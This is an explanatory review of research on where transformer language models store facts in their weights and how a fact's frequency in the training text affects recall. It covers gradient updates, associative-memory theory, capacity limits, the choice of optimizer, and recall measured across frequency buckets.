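# Where Language Models Store Facts in Their Weights, and How a Fact's Frequency in Training Affects It

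## What it means to store a fact, and how rarity is counted

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. After training, it can complete many factual sentences without looking anything up. Given "The capital of Poland is", for example, it assigns most of the probability to "Warsaw". The network contains no separate table of facts, so whatever produces that answer must be in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers want to know which weights store a given fact, and what changes when the training text mentions the fact ten times instead of ten thousand.

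The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is at the common end of that range and appears throughout any large collection of English text. The name of the chief executive of an obscure valve maker with forty employees is at the rare end and may appear only twice, once in a trade directory and once in a local newspaper.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, networks that pass a prompt through a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, and every layer then adds something to each vector. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write one layer, without its normalization steps, as

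h′ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

where h stands for the vectors that enter the layer and h′ for those that leave it. Attn is the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text. In the Polish example it can bring something about "Poland" to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next token. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on every position separately. Because each layer adds its result to what it received, a running sum, the residual stream, carries early results past all the later layers. At the end a decoding matrix turns the last vector into one score per token of the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

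In its simplest form the MLP layer has two weight matrices:

MLP(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

Multiplying x by W₁ compares x with every column of W₁ and gives one number per column, which is large when the two point in similar directions. W₁ typically has 4*d* columns, so the layer makes 4*d* comparisons. The function f damps the negative numbers, and each resulting number scales one row of W₂. The layer's output is the sum of the scaled rows. In the simplest case, a stored fact would be a column that matches "the capital of Poland", paired with a row that raises the score of "Warsaw". In a real model, a fact could just as well depend on hundreds of columns in several layers, with each column also serving many other facts.

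### One training step

During training, the model predicts each next token of a passage. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.05 if "Warsaw" had a probability of 0.95, and about 6.9 if the surname of the valve maker's chief executive had a probability of 0.001. The gradient G of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights W raises the loss fastest. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction, replacing W with W − ηG, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

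Katz and colleagues show what G looks like for a single matrix. If the matrix turned an input x into an output z = xW, then

G = xᵀδ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, an error signal that arrives from the layers above. The product xᵀδ is a whole matrix: its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of x times the j-th number of δ. At the output scores δ is easy to read. It equals p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. So the Warsaw passage produces an entry of −0.05 for the correct token and the valve maker's passage one of −0.999. A fact that the model already predicts well hardly moves the weights, while an unfamiliar one moves them a good deal each time it appears.

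After the step, the matrix's output for the same x shifts by −η|x|²δ, which lowers the error. Its output for a different input x′ shifts by −η(x′·x)δ. This shift is close to zero if x′ and x have little in common, which is why one matrix can hold many associations. When inputs overlap, a step on one also changes the output for the other, even if that is unwanted. For example, a step on another company's chief executive may also change the answer for the valve maker.

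Katz and colleagues call the combined effect on the MLP layer "imprint and shift". The step adds copies of the input to columns of W₁, or subtracts them, and moves rows of W₂ towards the vector of the target token. Their derivation covers a single prompt and a single step. Ordinary training sums the gradients of many passages before each step, so one newspaper article contributes one term to a long sum. Their analysis also matters for locating facts, because it implies that a single passage changes weights at all depths at once, as the residual stream carries the error signal from the output straight back to every MLP layer.

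### Facts as triples, and the closed-book test

Most of the research studies a narrow kind of fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) defines factual knowledge as a triple of subject, relationship and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). Triples are convenient because Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, holds millions of them, and a template can turn each one into a question. The same paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 such questions covering 16 kinds of relationship.

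The usual test is closed-book recall. Researchers give the model the question and perhaps some worked examples of the format, but no source text, and check whether the correct object appears in its answer. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) used a multiple-choice variant, the BEAR probe. The probe writes one sentence for each candidate ("The capital of Uganda is …") and treats the sentence to which the model assigns the highest likelihood as the model's answer.

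A model can answer a question correctly without having stored the fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models often do well on a person's nationality, which they may infer from the name, and on colours, where "red" is a good guess. A curve fitted by Christoph and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. It puts a model's chance of answering correctly at about 12% for facts with a count of zero in its training text. Some of these correct answers come from guessing among the options or inferring from related facts, and some probably involve facts that were in the text but that the counting method missed.

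### Three ways to count how rare a fact is

The most direct way to measure a fact's frequency is to count the passages that mention its subject and object together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for whole training sets. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. An entity linker, a program that maps names in text to database entries, took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes. They then read one document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant, so a count of ten may include only three or four documents that state the fact. They also excluded every question with a count of zero because they thought a linking error was the likely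 cause, which removed some of the rarest facts from the test.

Counts also depend on the size of the passage searched. Christoph and colleagues required both names to appear in one sentence and accepted aliases, so "Boeing" counts for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes", but they did not check that the sentence states the relation. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted chunks, the units of text a model processes in training. They also examined errors in name matching. "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the team may refer to it only as "the team". Searching for every alias and ignoring capitalization lowered precision to as little as 27%. The *LMEnt* index, which combines hyperlinks, entity linking and pronoun resolution, stayed above 97%.

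Popularity is a much easier substitute to measure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the monthly Wikipedia page views of the subject, partly because linking entities over billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and partly because the makers of models such as GPT-3 never released their training text. But page views measure what people look up rather than what the training text contains. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares entities' 2024 page views with how often their names occur in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and finds weak correlations of 0.335 and 0.351. Popularity is also measured per entity rather than per fact, so Poland has the same page views whether the question is about its capital or about a deputy minister in 1923.

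Joint mentions of two entities predict recall better than mentions of either one alone. For a one-billion-parameter model, Gottesman and colleagues compared the number of chunks containing both entities with the number containing each one alone and with each entity's page views. The joint count tracked accuracy best. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, found the same for questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and tested each measure with the others held constant. For rare facts, where the two entities share fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of the subject alone or the answer alone no longer correlate with accuracy.

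Privacy researchers instead count exact repetitions of a text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable if the model reproduces it word for word when prompted with the tokens that preceded it in training. They tested continuations of 50 tokens. To see how many a model could guess without training on the passages, they gave the same prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the passages.

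Counts of repetitions and joint mentions can differ widely. Thousands of documents may mention Poland and Warsaw together while almost every sentence in them occurs only once. If 800 websites copy the valve maker's press release, the fact has 800 joint mentions but only one wording. Counting repetitions distinguishes those copies from 800 independent statements, which counting joint mentions does not. But repetition counts measure memory for a wording, and a model can state a fact without reproducing any particular sentence about it.

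### Sorting facts into buckets

A single fact is either recalled or missed, so researchers group facts of similar frequency and report the share recalled in each group. These groups, called frequency buckets, usually cover wider ranges at higher counts, because entity counts are so uneven that buckets of equal width would put nearly everything into the lowest one. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows this unevenness for 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, where a few, such as the United States and France, appear very often and the great majority appear far less.

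Studies that have only popularity data use coarser groups. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses three bins of page views. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares facts from the least viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth.

| Study | Unit of the count | Buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents with both entities | 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and on in tenfold steps |
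| Christoph and colleagues | Sentences with both entities | Lower bound included, upper bound excluded: bounds of 8 and 16 hold counts of 8 to 15 |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Chunks with both entities | 1 to 10, and on to more than 1,000 |
| *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* | Monthly page views of the subject | Low, middle, high |
| Calderon and colleagues | Page views of the source article | Bottom 20%, top 20% |
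| Carlini and colleagues | Exact copies of a text | Narrow ranges such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861 |

"Rare" therefore means different things in different studies. Most of the trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues used concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Even the bottom fifth of facts in Calderon and colleagues' study appear in Wikipedia. The valve maker's chief executive is probably rarer than almost anything in these tests, so applying results about "tail facts" to such a case requires extrapolation.

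Buckets also differ in ways other than their counts. In the OLMo text, countries mentioned more often tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could judge which of two countries is bigger by how familiar their names are. Such differences may partly explain a gap between buckets.

### Three meanings of "the fact is stored here"

The claim that a model stores a fact in certain weights may mean that the model can produce the fact, that deleting those weights destroys it, or that training on the fact changed those weights. There can be good evidence for one of these even when another is false.

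Closed-book questions test whether a model can produce a fact, not where the fact is stored. A model can also fail to answer them when it has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the object, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the object there or answer a question placed in the same context. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Recall of verbatim text similarly depends on the prompt. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues tested reproduced 33% of their sequences after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. A wrong answer about the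 valve maker is therefore weak evidence that the weights hold nothing about it.

Deletion experiments test which weights the model needs to answer a question. They require a control, because removing weights that the model uses to read any question will also remove its answer about Warsaw. Tracing experiments, which interfere with a model's internal activations, and editing experiments, which overwrite some of its weights, give less direct evidence about which weights are needed. Overwriting a set of weights may change an answer even if deleting those weights would not erase it.

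Gradients and influence estimates concern the effect of training, but a large gradient in a layer does not establish that a memory depends on that layer. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of their training images a random wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorizing the individual image. These images contributed as much to the size of the gradients as all the correctly labelled ones together, and they did so throughout the network, with no layer standing out. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network still gave the memorized wrong labels almost every time, so it did not need the changes that the mislabelled images had made to those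 layers. Removing a handful of well-chosen neurons, however, was often enough to change a prediction. Memorizing a mislabelled image differs from learning a fact, so whether language models behave this way needs separate evidence.

A fact's frequency also affects how much a model's recall of it depends on any one training example. One can measure what an example contributed by comparing models trained with and without it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies this comparison to 2.01 million examples, about 38,000 of which had at least one near-copy. Among those, removing an example tended to matter less the more near-copies it had (a correlation of −0.39), because the copies remained in the training set. A model trained without one passage about Warsaw would still learn the fact from other passages, but a model trained without the directory entry and the newspaper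 article could not learn the chief executive's name.

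## What theory predicts for common and rare facts

A model trained on the only two mentions of a valve maker's chief executive can still answer with someone else's name. Theorists have explained how this happens in models small enough to analyse exactly, often a single weight matrix that must store many facts of unequal frequency. They treat the matrix as an associative memory, which returns a stored output direction when given the matching input direction.

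### Many facts in one matrix

Each fact has a key k, a vector for the subject (or for the subject and relation together), and a value v, a vector for the answer. With vectors written as columns, the matrix is a sum with one term per fact:

W = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢkᵢᵀ

The product vkᵀ, called an outer product, has the same form as the gradient of a single training example. The number c is the strength with which the matrix stores the fact. To look up fact j, the model multiplies W by its key:

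Wkⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

The matrix returns a mixture of all its stored answers, each scaled by its strength and by how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. The model then picks the answer whose vector best matches this mixture. If all keys are at right angles, the matrix returns only the correct answer, so the model can recall even a very weak fact. But a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* vectors at right angles, so if a model stores more facts than that, some of their keys must overlap.

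Suppose a matrix stores the chief executives of a carmaker, a bank and the valve maker, with strengths 10, 5 and 1. The keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the three answers are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other.

| Strengths | Question about | Score of carmaker's executive | Score of bank's executive | Score of valve maker's executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 1 | Carmaker | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
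| 10, 5, 1 | Bank | 0 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10, 5, 1 | Valve maker | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Carmaker | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Bank | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Valve maker | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

When the facts are stored with unequal strengths, the model outputs the carmaker's executive when asked about the valve maker. The rare fact is in the matrix, but the wrong answer scores higher. If all three facts are stored with equal strength, the model recalls each of them.

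Strengthening only the rare fact hardly helps. Its strength must be above 6 for the model to stop answering the rare fact's question with the carmaker's executive, but above 6.25 the model starts giving the rare fact's answer to the question about the bank too.

### Why strength follows frequency

The simplest analysis starts training from W = 0, where every answer is equally probable and the error is therefore equally large for every fact. If fact i appears nᵢ times in a batch of B examples, one step of gradient descent gives

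W = η Σᵢ (nᵢ/B)(vᵢ − v̄)kᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate and v̄ is the average of all answer vectors. When the answers are at right angles and equally long, subtracting v̄ lowers all scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. What remains is the sum of outer products with cᵢ = ηnᵢ/B, so strength is proportional to frequency. Facts that appear in the ratio 10 : 5 : 1 produce exactly the failure in the example.

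Further steps reduce the imbalance, because a fact stops moving the weights much once the model predicts it well. For a single matrix the loss is also convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and with enough steps it would find a matrix that recalls all three. But learning rare facts this way is slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, proved that under gradient descent the loss on a fact with frequency p falls roughly as 1/(pt) after t steps, so a fact that is 1,000 times rarer needs about 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Their proof assumes keys at right angles, so this delay is in addition to any confusion between overlapping keys.

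The learning rate and batch size also affect how evenly a matrix stores its facts. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) derived an approximate formula for a fact's strength after training on one example at a time. In the paper's numerical illustration, strength grew roughly in proportion to frequency with a learning rate of 0.001, as frequency to the power 0.35 with a rate of 0.1, and as frequency to the power 0.05 with a rate of 10. A fact seen 100 times as often as another would then be about 100 times as strong at the lowest rate, 5 times at the middle rate and 1.3 times at the highest.

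When the matrix is short of space, storing one fact with a large step can overwrite others. This is a simple case of gradient interference, in which updates from some examples undo what the model learned from another. Small steps overwrite less, but a rare fact may never become strong enough. Cabannes and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a large learning rate, while there is space, and lowering it later.

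Small batches help the model learn rare facts for a similar reason. If an example is processed alone, it moves the matrix by a full step however rare it is, whereas in a large batch its share of the step is proportional to its frequency. But developers of large models need large batches to use their hardware efficiently, and large steps can make training unstable, so the settings that favour rare facts in this theory are mostly impractical.

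### The price of storing by frequency

Cabannes and colleagues also calculated how many facts a matrix loses when it stores them by frequency. They assumed random keys and a Zipf law, under which the x-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to x^−α. They measured error as the chance of a wrong answer when each fact is asked about as often as it appeared in training.

Roughly, a matrix with *d* rows and columns recalls a fact if *d* times the square of the fact's strength exceeds the noise from the strongest competing answer. If strength equals frequency, the few most common facts produce nearly all of that noise, so it is about constant. The fact ranked *x* is then recalled if d·x^−2α > constant, which holds for only about the top d^(1/2α) facts. For α = 2 and *d* = 10,000, that is around ten facts. The error is the total frequency of the remaining facts, which is about d^−(α−1)/2α,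 or d^−1/4 in this case.

A better scheme stores roughly the *d* most common facts with equal strength and leaves out the rest. Its error falls as d^−(α−1), which is 1/d for α = 2. Halving the error then requires doubling *d*, compared with multiplying it by 16 when storing by frequency.

Storing every fact equally works only if there are at most about *d* facts. In a simulation with 100 facts, the error stayed high until *d* approached 100, then fell quickly towards zero. When *d* was smaller, the rare facts added so much noise that the matrix got the common ones wrong too. So when *d* is too small for all the facts, a matrix with the lowest average error leaves out rare ones, such as the fact about the valve maker.

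Limited data adds a separate error of about T^−(1−1/α) for T training examples, because the model cannot store facts that don't appear in them. For α = 2, halving this error takes four times as much data.

### How many facts fit

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix with d² numbers can hold nearly d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, rather than only about *d*. Their proof assumes that keys and values are random unit vectors, all facts have equal strength, and no two subjects share an answer.

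The last assumption, that all answers differ, explains most of the difference. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If all answers differ, most unrelated facts change a given wrong answer's score by a key overlap times a value overlap, or about 1/d. N such changes with random signs add up to about √N/d, which stays small as long as N is well below d². In the setting of Cabannes and colleagues, many subjects share a few answers. Each fact then adds a full key overlap of about 1/√d to the score of its shared answer, and the sum of these overlaps exceeds the signal once N passes about *d*. The assumption of distinct answers holds for country capitals but not for nationalities or occupations, which many people share.

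Nichani and colleagues extended the result to an MLP layer, whose capacity also grows nearly in proportion to its number of weights. They then trained small memories of both kinds on increasingly large sets of facts and recorded the largest set on which each reached 99% accuracy. The capacities grew as predicted. Experiments with synthetic biographies have found the same relationship in trained language models.

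The same paper shows that in a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, either layer can hold all the facts if it has enough weights. In experiments, extra weights in one layer could make up for fewer in the other. Capacity alone therefore does not determine which layer stores the name of the valve maker's chief executive.

Nichani and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the average loss of any kind of memory when facts differ in frequency. If each fact has one of M equally likely answers, the average loss of a memory of B bits is at least log M times the total frequency of all facts except the B/log M most common. A memory can come close to this limit only if it uses its bits for the most common facts and leaves out the rare ones.

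In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient way to set an MLP's weights by formula. Their MLP turns each key into a compressed code for its answer, and a linear layer expands the code. Their networks needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues to store the same number of facts. They also found that the more facts they stored in an MLP of a given size, the harder it was for a transformer to use that MLP.

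Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, explain this trade-off with the decoding margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor. For F facts in an MLP with *m* hidden units, random keys and values, and a constant C, they proved that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F/(md))

The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the other term is cross-talk, the interference from all the other facts. A transformer's attention layer delivers a noisy version of the key, so the fact's margin must be large enough to absorb the noise. In experiments, an MLP that produced the correct output for every exact key still failed inside a transformer until its smallest margin was clearly above zero.

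The worked example shows how this could affect a rare fact. With strengths of 10, 5 and 6.1, the valve maker's executive scores 6.1, only slightly more than the carmaker's executive, who scores 6. If attention delivers the key (0.61, 0.79) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the carmaker's executive scores higher.

The title of the 2026 paper refers to a theorem that any MLP can be rewritten as an outer-product memory (called "Hebbian" in neuroscience) over its stored examples, after a transformation of the keys. The outer-product picture therefore applies to MLP layers as well as to single matrices. But the rewriting is an algebraic identity that holds whenever the examples are varied enough, even for untrained networks, so it does not show that training stores facts as separate terms. Both papers require the MLP to recall every fact in a set, and neither makes some facts more frequent than others.

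### Fact salience and the pull of the plausible answer

A model can also get a fact wrong by ignoring the subject and answering from the relation alone. Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified one-layer transformer goes through such a stage even when all facts are equally frequent. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers go with "capital" and names a random capital for France, then later learns to use the country. This happens because "capital" appears with every country, so the model gets many more updates for the relation than for any one subject.

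Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied how further training can push a model back towards such answers. They defined the salience of a fact (s, r, a) in a one-layer transformer as

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀW_Vφ(s)

where φ gives the fixed vector of each token and W_V is the matrix that attention uses to turn tokens into output. Salience is the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer. Because they assumed token vectors at right angles, it corresponds to the strength c in the outer-product sum.

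After one pass through the training text, a fact that appeared n times provably has a salience of at least n times a positive constant times the learning rate. The proof assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the subject does not appear too often in other facts, since training on those facts lowers the score of this answer.

The more salient a fact is, the less attention its subject needs. The model divides its attention between the subject and the question's wording, and it answers wrongly if the subject's share is b/S or less, where S is the fact's salience and b is a constant. If b were 0.5, the subject would need more than 10% of the attention for a fact with a salience of 5, and more than 50% for a fact with a salience of 1.

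Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on questions and answers, changes how much attention the model gives to a question's subject relative to its wording. For a well-known fact, the subject raises the probability of the right answer more than the wording does, so the gradient increases attention to subjects. The wording may have the larger effect when the fact is little known, because the word "occupation" makes "actor" a reasonable guess. The gradient then reduces attention to the subject, and in this theoretical model it does so for every question about occupations.

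Ghosal and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where they controlled how often each subject appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the rarest. This gap appeared even though the model could complete all the facts in the pretraining format, and it shrank with longer pretraining.

They then fine-tuned language models with about seven billion parameters on PopQA questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set used popular subjects and the other obscure ones, with the same relations and answers in both. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, compared with 20.1% without fine-tuning. The gap was largest on less popular test questions. Llama-7B also attended more to the subject after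 training on popular subjects, as the theory predicts. These experiments measured popularity and attention. The link to frequency and salience is inferred, because nobody knows how to compute salience in a model with many layers.

The results imply that some failures on rare facts come from the way a model processes the question, and that W_V may still hold the answer. They also suggest that adding obscure facts to the fine-tuning data can make recall of obscure facts worse.

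### Optimizers that even out the update

If common facts are stored more strongly because they dominate the gradient, a different optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, should help rare facts. Adam, long the standard optimizer, rescales the update to each entry of a weight matrix separately, according to the size of that entry's recent gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, rescales the update to the matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient into outer products whose directions are at right angles to each other, each with a size called its singular value, and sets all the sizes to 1.

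When keys and answers are at right angles, each of these outer products corresponds to one fact, and its size at the start of training is the fact's frequency. Muon then takes equally large steps on the fact about Warsaw and the fact about the valve maker. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, the loss on every fact falls exponentially at the same rate under Muon.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for K facts divided into a common and a rare group. If a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the training examples, one step of plain gradient descent that makes the best-learned fact nearly certain leaves the worst-learned at a probability of about K^(−15/16), hardly better than the 1/K of a blind guess. Under Muon, all facts reach nearly the same probability. Adam's result depends on the vectors that represent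 the facts, because Adam treats each matrix entry separately. It balances facts that occupy different entries but can fail badly when several facts share entries.

To test this, they used different optimizers to train a 160-million-parameter model on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. With every optimizer, the model learned the most common people almost perfectly. On the rarest, Muon did clearly better than Adam, and Adam did better than gradient descent with momentum. Most of Muon's advantage remained when they used it only for the MLP layers and the attention matrices that carry content (value and output). Using it only for the matrices that determine where attention goes (query and key) helped little.

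The pattern was the same on ordinary web text. With standard MLP layers, the loss on held-out text was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon on the MLP and content-carrying matrices gave a loss of 3.59, while using it on the query and key matrices gave 3.89. This fits the view that facts sit mainly in the MLP and content-carrying matrices, but loss on web text also reflects how well a model predicts grammar, style and everything else. The test with invented people is better evidence because it measured recall at known frequencies. But it shows only which matrices benefit from Muon, and a matrix could benefit without storing the facts.

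The proofs assume that the keys for different facts are at right angles to each other, and that the answers are too. Wang and colleagues checked this for 3,000 facts in Llama3-8b-instruct and found average angles close to 90 degrees. Similar facts, such as who runs each of two small manufacturers, could still have smaller angles between them.

Applying Muon's rule to the matrix in the worked example still gives the wrong answer to the valve maker's question. With strengths of 10, 5 and 1, the scores change from 6, 4 and 1 to about 0.59, 0.79 and 0.16. The keys have only two dimensions, so there are only two directions to even out, and the two common facts dominate both.

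Random keys overlap much less in higher dimensions. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of right angles and asked how many facts a matrix recalls after one step. If fact frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the matrix recalls about the d^(1/(2α)) most common facts with gradient descent and the d^(1+1/(2α)) most common with Muon. For α = 1.5 and *d* = 1,000, that is about 10 facts and 10,000. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be very large, so they are more reliable for how capacity grows than for actual numbers. Simulations agreed with the predicted growth.

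In this analysis, Muon's advantage over gradient descent is limited by small batches and comes early in training. No optimizer can learn a fact that is missing from the batch, so with small batches both methods recall only about the B^(1/α) most common facts. In a simplified version of longer training, gradient descent starts much more slowly than Muon, but once it has stored about *d* facts, it approaches the final limit of about d² at the same rate. How much the optimizer matters for rare facts therefore depends on how far training gets.

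### From one matrix to a trained model

A theory of one matrix cannot predict how training divides a fact among the dozens of layers in a real model, or whether rare facts end up in different layers from common ones. Most of these analyses also fix the keys in advance, whereas real models learn them, which can greatly change capacity. Cabannes and colleagues trained the keys along with the matrix and stored 100 associations with five possible answers without error in only two dimensions. If training produces more distinct keys for common names than for rare ones, frequency would affect recall in a way that the fixed-key models leave out.

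Natural text also breaks the assumption that every training example states one fact. A passage can name both the subject and the object of a fact without stating it, so the n in a theorem is not the same as a count of joint mentions. The model also learns from other passages between statements of a fact, and analyses of a single training step cannot show how those passages affect a fact learned earlier. Theories of competition between frequent and rare tasks address this effect.

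Finally, nearly all of these models give each fact one key, whereas a transformer produces a somewhat different key for each wording of a question. The 800 copies of the valve maker's press release would strengthen one key 800 times, while independent reports would strengthen many neighbouring keys, making a newly worded question more likely to land near one of them. The directory entry and the newspaper article provide two keys at most. A question worded differently from both may land closer to the key of a better-known company, even if the transformer could complete both original sentences.

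## Recall compared across frequency buckets

If a model stores common facts more strongly than rare ones, it should recall more of the facts that appear often in its training text. Researchers test this by comparing closed-book recall across frequency buckets.

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia questions rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, also from 2022, found a similar rise with page views. Its PopQA questions come from triples sampled from Wikidata, and many concern subjects that few people look up. Larger models did better mainly on the popular subjects.

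### Eight models trained on the same text

Comparing ready-made models doesn't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training text. Christoph and colleagues avoided this problem by training eight models on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, four with around 200 million parameters and four with around 400 million. Of the four designs, GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers. xLSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text token by token and carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. Mamba2 is a state-space model, a related design that also carries a summary forward.

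They scored each model on the BEAR probe, bucket by bucket. To get one figure per model, they averaged the accuracies of the buckets, giving a bucket with lower bound *l* the weight

w = exp(−0.05·l)

A bucket that starts at 1 has a weight of 0.951, one that starts at 16 has 0.449, and one that starts at 64 has 0.041. A model that recalled 20%, 35% and 55% of the facts in these three buckets would have a weighted score of 26%, compared with a plain average of 37%. Buckets that start above 100 hardly affect the score. The actual scores ranged from 21.7% for the small xLSTM to 27.9% for the medium LLaMA.

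| Design | Below 1,024 sentences: small | Below 1,024: medium | 1,024 or more: small | 1,024 or more: medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| LLaMA | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Christoph and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly on low-frequency facts, but these figures support the narrower claim that model size has a consistent effect only on those facts. On facts that appear in fewer than 1,024 sentences, every medium model beats the small model of the same design by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. On more frequent facts, the difference ranges from −3.3 to +4.1 points. The gap between the best and worst model is wider for the frequent facts (9.3 points) than for the others (6.5). The overall accuracies imply that only about 3% of the facts appear in at least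 1,024 sentences, so chance affects the results for frequent facts more.

The size effect can be reconciled with the PopQA result, in which larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, if extra size helps most with moderately frequent facts, which a small model misses and a larger one can learn. The gains in Christoph and colleagues' study came in buckets up to about 128 sentences, and a fact that Wikipedia mentions 100 times is not obscure.

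Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve to the individual facts:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α)

F is the chance of a correct answer about a fact that occurs x times. L₀ is the error rate that no amount of repetition would remove, x₀ sets the starting point, and α describes how quickly a model benefits from further occurrences. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88 for all models, with α ranging from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 to 0.120 for the medium LLaMA. At 10 occurrences, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 28% for the small GPT-2 and 34% for the medium LLaMA. At 100 occurrences, it is 40% for the small GPT-2 and 49% for the medium LLaMA.

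The curve fits frequent facts badly. For the small GPT-2, it predicts 51% accuracy at 1,000 occurrences and doesn't reach 83%, the model's actual score on the most frequent facts, until about 400 million. So α mainly summarizes the lower buckets, where nearly all the facts are. It is still useful because it depends little on the choice of test questions. Christoph and colleagues drew two sets of 1,000 facts, one in which 80% of the facts occurred fewer than eight times and one in which 80% occurred at least eight times. Plain accuracy differed greatly between the two sets, the weighted score differed less, and α differed least.

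They also tested the models at 42 points during training, each time sorting the facts by how often they had appeared so far. Accuracy in the lower buckets levelled off fairly early. For facts that have appeared ten times, for example, accuracy is about the same halfway through training as at the end. This shows no sign of heavy forgetting, but the facts in the bucket differ between the two points, and their ten occurrences may be much further apart by the end of training.

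### Correct answers without a matching passage

The fitted curve gives a 12% chance of a correct answer at a count of zero, and 8% on a larger version of the BEAR fact set. Christoph and colleagues attribute these correct answers to guesses, related facts and sentences the count missed, but they cannot separate the three with their data. The weighted score excludes facts with a count of zero by giving their bucket a weight of 0.

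The multiple-choice format probably accounts for part of the 12%, because even a vague association can favour one option over the others. Calderon and colleagues used open questions and excluded facts that were easy to guess. In fewer than 0.5% of their cases, a model could answer all four questions about a fact without intermediate reasoning but could not supply the fact in its original passage. Requiring all four answers made their test much stricter, but the result suggests that lucky guesses are rare when a model has no options to choose from.

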